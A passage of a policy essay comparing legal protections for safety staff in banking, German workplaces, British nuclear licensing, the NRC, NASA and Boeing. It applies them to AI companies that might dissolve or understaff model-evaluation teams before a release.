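This rule gives weaker protection than the German one because a board can approve a removal for any reason. But the chief executive has to explain the decision beforehand to people who don't run the business, and the head of risk can give them the other side. The rule makes little difference if the board habitually agrees with the chief executive. It also covers only the person in charge, so a bank could keep its head of risk and move most of the staff elsewhere, though it would then have to argue that the department still had enough resources.

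### Safety engineers in German workplaces

Germany's Occupational Safety Act of 1973 comes closer to protecting ordinary safety staff. It requires employers to appoint company doctors and occupational safety specialists, including safety engineers, who advise on preventing accidents and illness at work. Employers may not instruct them on professional questions or put them at a disadvantage for doing their job.

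If a safety engineer proposes a measure and the head of the plant rejects it, the engineer can take the proposal to the employer's top management. If management also rejects it, management must give its reasons in writing and send a copy to the works council, which represents the employees. If an AI evaluator had the same right and asked for two more weeks of testing, the company would have to grant the time or explain its refusal in writing.

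The works council must also agree before the company appoints or removes one of its own safety engineers, or expands or narrows the engineer's tasks. The rule on tasks is unusual because it covers removals in which someone keeps the title and salary but loses the work. A company that can't get the council's agreement can go to a conciliation board. The senior safety specialist must report directly to the head of the establishment, and in 2009 the Federal Labour Court upheld a municipal safety engineer's right to that reporting line.

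Germany's accident insurers also set minimum hours for company doctors and safety specialists. In the most dangerous group of trades, the two together must provide 2.5 hours of basic support per employee per year. This makes it harder for a company to keep the post but give it too little time. A minimum would be harder to set for a new AI model than for workplaces, where hazards are fairly well understood.

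Most AI companies in California have no works council, so someone else would have to do its job. A works council also has its own interest in safety because the employees it represents are the ones who get hurt, whereas the people most at risk from an AI model usually don't work for the company that made it.

### Staffing changes at a British nuclear site

The most useful rule for cases where an AI company wants to break up a whole team comes from British nuclear regulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. *LC 36*, ONR's guide for inspectors on condition 36, explains that the operator must have enough money and people to run the site safely, and must control any change to its organisation that could affect safety.

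The operator begins with a "nuclear baseline", a record showing that its structure, staff and skills are enough to manage safety. According to ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), the baseline should include every post or role that could affect nuclear safety, even indirectly. ONR defines a post as a position on the organisation chart and a role as a particular activity or responsibility. The distinction is helpful for AI because a company can delete a post and reassign its roles, or keep the post and let the roles lapse.

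Before making a change, the operator classifies it by how much it could affect safety and writes a justification proportionate to the risk. It must plan how to control the change during the process and review the results afterwards. The regulator can order the operator to stop, and the operator needs the regulator's consent to resume. The rule covers changes at headquarters and on the board as well as on the site.

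ONR's inspectors also look for ways operators get around the rule. One is "salami slicing", in which an operator splits a big change into small ones that each look harmless. OpenAI rearranged its safety teams at least six times in a little over two years. A British nuclear operator would have had to consider those changes together, even if each was sensible. Inspectors also check whether the people in safety posts can do the work, since ONR doesn't accept "the mere occupation of posts" as enough. They treat long-running staff shortages and unfunded safety improvements as warning signs.

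The condition allows an operator to dissolve a team if the operator can show that other people with the right skills and enough time will take over each role. A company can therefore still move safety staff into product teams, provided it does what it claims.

The British government has accepted proposals that will change who grants nuclear site licences and how, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*.

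### A formal objection at the nuclear regulator

Other rules protect the authority of safety staff by requiring the organisation to respond to their objections. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a Differing Professional Opinion. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, three people review it, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a similar procedure for a government AGI project.

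The NRC has a separate procedure, called non-concurrence, for decisions it has not yet made. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to endorse it and give reasons. Managers must answer those reasons before they finalise the document.

Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the first procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive an earthquake on nearby faults. The review panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The process took more than a year, and the plant kept operating throughout.

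Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had to study his argument, whereas the two memos about the Shuttle's booster joint went unanswered. But a procedure that takes a year is useless to an evaluator whose model comes out in three weeks. Non-concurrence is the better precedent for AI because it applies before the decision is made. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using dissent channels, even though most agencies forbid retaliation.

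### NASA's safety office before Columbia

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator and had authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office in 1986, which gave safety staff a much stronger formal position.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety office had never received the authority the earlier commission intended. Its head lacked direct control over safety work at the field centres. The centres and programmes still funded that work, so safety engineers could report findings that displeased the people funding them.

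Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the decisive teleconference before Challenger's last launch. Seventeen years later, while Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned the requests down. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but their presence made almost no difference. The accident board found that they were passive and did not challenge the analysis.

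The board recommended that an independent technical authority control the Shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. Headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now divides the job among separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding comes from outside the programme, and a programme manager needs their agreement when a decision involves a significant safety risk. An engineer who objects to a decision can also file a formal dissent. Both sides set out the facts and their positions in writing, and the dispute goes up one level at a time, if necessary to the administrator.

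The new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the Shuttle Discovery. Its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both went on record against launching until NASA redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They didn't take their objections further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

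The flight's success doesn't prove Griffin was right, since NASA had twice drawn the wrong conclusion from earlier safe landings. But its process had improved, because two senior people who weren't responsible for delivering the launch could say no on the record, and the administrator had to overrule them under his own name. AI companies could copy this quite easily. A chief executive determined to release a model could still do so, but there would be a clear record of who had known what.

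### Boeing's certification engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do part of its inspection work. At Boeing, company engineers check designs with the FAA's authority, but Boeing decides their pay. The comparison with AI safety staff is imperfect because AI evaluators usually have no public authority, but they face similar pressure.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. A House committee that investigated the crashes obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the responding engineers with delegated FAA authority, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. The survey measured perceptions and doesn't show that pressure caused the faults in the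 737 MAX.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the engineers a manufacturer chooses for inspection work and protects their direct contact with the agency. A supervisor at a maker of large airliners who interferes with these engineers can face a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning them other duties that conflict with the inspection work. An AI company might break a similar rule if it told its evaluators to help with a model's launch as well as test the model.

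The problem continued after the law passed. In 2021 the FAA surveyed 32 of Boeing's delegated engineers, and about a third reported pressure or other obstacles. The sample was tiny, and the law was only months old. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the group, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn.

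NASA's and Boeing's rules had the same weakness. Safety staff had a formal right to object, but people who had to meet a schedule still had some control over the safety staff's money.

### Proposals for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed a team, independent of senior management, that would report to the board on whether the company's risk management works. It wouldn't replace the evaluators. If a company promised three weeks of testing and did four days, the auditors would discover this and tell the board. Schuett thinks they could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. He acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practice.

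Another common proposal is to appoint an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues made such a post one of the criteria in their assessment of twelve companies. Anthropic scored 75% on it, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. They calculated that a company that adopted the best governance practice of each of its rivals would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying their competitors' written rules. A stronger rule, inferred from the EU's banking rules, would have this executive report to the board and require the board's approval for a removal.

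The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already contains a rule of this kind. A company can satisfy it by giving an executive the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, provided that the executive isn't also responsible for research or product development. This condition resembles the GDPR's rule on conflicts of interest. To meet it, a company that puts research and safety under one vice-president would need another executive to do the monitoring.

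In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Under the code of practice, boards should oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power, but the code sets no amount. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was vague, so any rule that reserves a share of resources for safety should also define what it is a share of and when the team can use it.

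The idea of requiring a private company to record dissent before each release is inferred from practices at NASA and the NRC. The lead evaluators could write on a page of the release document whether they agree with the release and why. The chief executive would have to answer any objection before signing, and the board would receive the page unedited.

The idea of requiring AI companies to notify a regulator when they dissolve a safety team is inferred from the British nuclear condition. Existing AI rules could require something similar, but only incidentally. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies that follow the EU code send updated frameworks to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Dissolving a safety team could trigger either duty if the framework describes the team, but might trigger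 neither if it doesn't. Even when a duty applies, the company could report the change after making it.

A duty to give notice would have been useful in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and OpenAI denied it. A regulator with a list of the team's roles, and who was responsible for each before and after the reported change, could have quickly settled most of the dispute.

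### A team of ten and a release in three weeks

Suppose an AI company wants to dissolve its ten-person evaluation team and move the members into product groups. It plans to release a new model in three weeks, and the team needs another 120 person-days to finish testing it. Ten people working five days a week have 150 person-days in that time, so the team can finish before the release if it stays together.

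After the change, three of the ten would continue testing and the other seven would work on products. The three could do 45 person-days of work before the release, leaving 75 undone. They would need 40 working days in total, or eight weeks, to finish the tests.

Under the British nuclear rule, a company would have to write this down before making the change. It could delay the release by five weeks, bring in more evaluators, or explain why it is safe to drop more than half of the remaining tests. It could also postpone the reorganisation until after the release. That would have almost no downside, so a company that refused would be expected to explain why. Whatever the company chose, the regulator could halt the change.

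None of the other rules would require the company to do this calculation. The table applies each of these other rules to the same team, assuming its members held the protected posts, so every row is an inference.

| Rule | What the company would have to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Avoid dismissing or penalising anyone for their findings | Dissolve the team in a genuine reorganisation |
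| German data protection law | Keep employing the protected officer unless there is a very serious cause | Move colleagues who lack this protection |
| EU banking rules | Get the board's approval before removing the team's head | Move the other nine, if the department keeps enough resources |
| German workplace safety law | Get the works council's consent to remove evaluators or narrow their tasks | Ask a conciliation board to decide |
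| British nuclear licence | Justify the change beforehand, and stop if the regulator orders it | Dissolve the team if others can cover its work |
| NRC procedures | Answer a written objection | Release the model during a long review |
| NASA's technical authority | Get an independent official's agreement to the risk, or overrule that official openly | Release the model over a recorded objection |
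| US aviation law of 2020 | Keep supervisors from threatening evaluators or giving them conflicting duties | Reorganise without threats or conflicts |

The NASA rule would probably have the most effect on the release. Even if the safety team was already gone, an independent official would have to accept the risk before a model missing 75 days of testing could be released. An AI law would do well to borrow from both rules, since the British one protects the team's capacity to do its work and NASA's protects its say in decisions.

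### Empty posts, slow changes and small companies

A company can satisfy most of these rules with a post that exists only in name, and Columbia is the clearest warning of this. Regulators can help prevent it by examining the work instead of the title, as ONR's inspectors do when they ask whether staff have the time and skill for their roles. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so was partly checking his own decisions. Someone would need the power to ask AI companies for such details, and no US regulator has a power over them comparable to ONR's.

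The rules also slow reorganisation, which is sometimes bad for safety. After an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, a company may need to move 30 engineers to monitoring the same day, and making them wait for a committee would be absurd. An AI rule could let a company add safety staff immediately, or move them in an emergency, and file the justification within a week or so. Most other changes can wait. If two people need five days to assess the move of a ten-person team, the assessment takes ten person-days, about as much work as the team does in one day.

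A worse side effect is that companies may avoid creating safety teams if they are hard to dissolve. A rule that protected only existing posts would not apply to a company with no evaluators. The British condition deals with this by requiring enough staff in the first place. An AI law would need a similar minimum, and nobody yet knows how to set one well. Ten evaluators could be far too many for one model and too few for another, so it would probably make more sense to list the tasks that somebody competent must have time to do.

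Small companies would find a separate head of risk, an audit team and a reserve of computing power expensive. If a safety executive and two auditors cost $1.5 million a year, that is 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 15% for one that earns $10 million. The EU lets smaller banks give the risk or compliance job to a senior person with other duties, provided that person has enough time and no conflict of interest. ONR accepts a simpler process at less hazardous sites.

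ONR's exemption suits AI better than the other one. The number of employees is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, since xAI had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025 while it was building some of the most capable models in the world. A small company that makes a harmless translation tool could reasonably skip nearly all of these rules, but a company of the same size that trains a model able to break into other people's computers should have to show who tests the model and who can delay its release.
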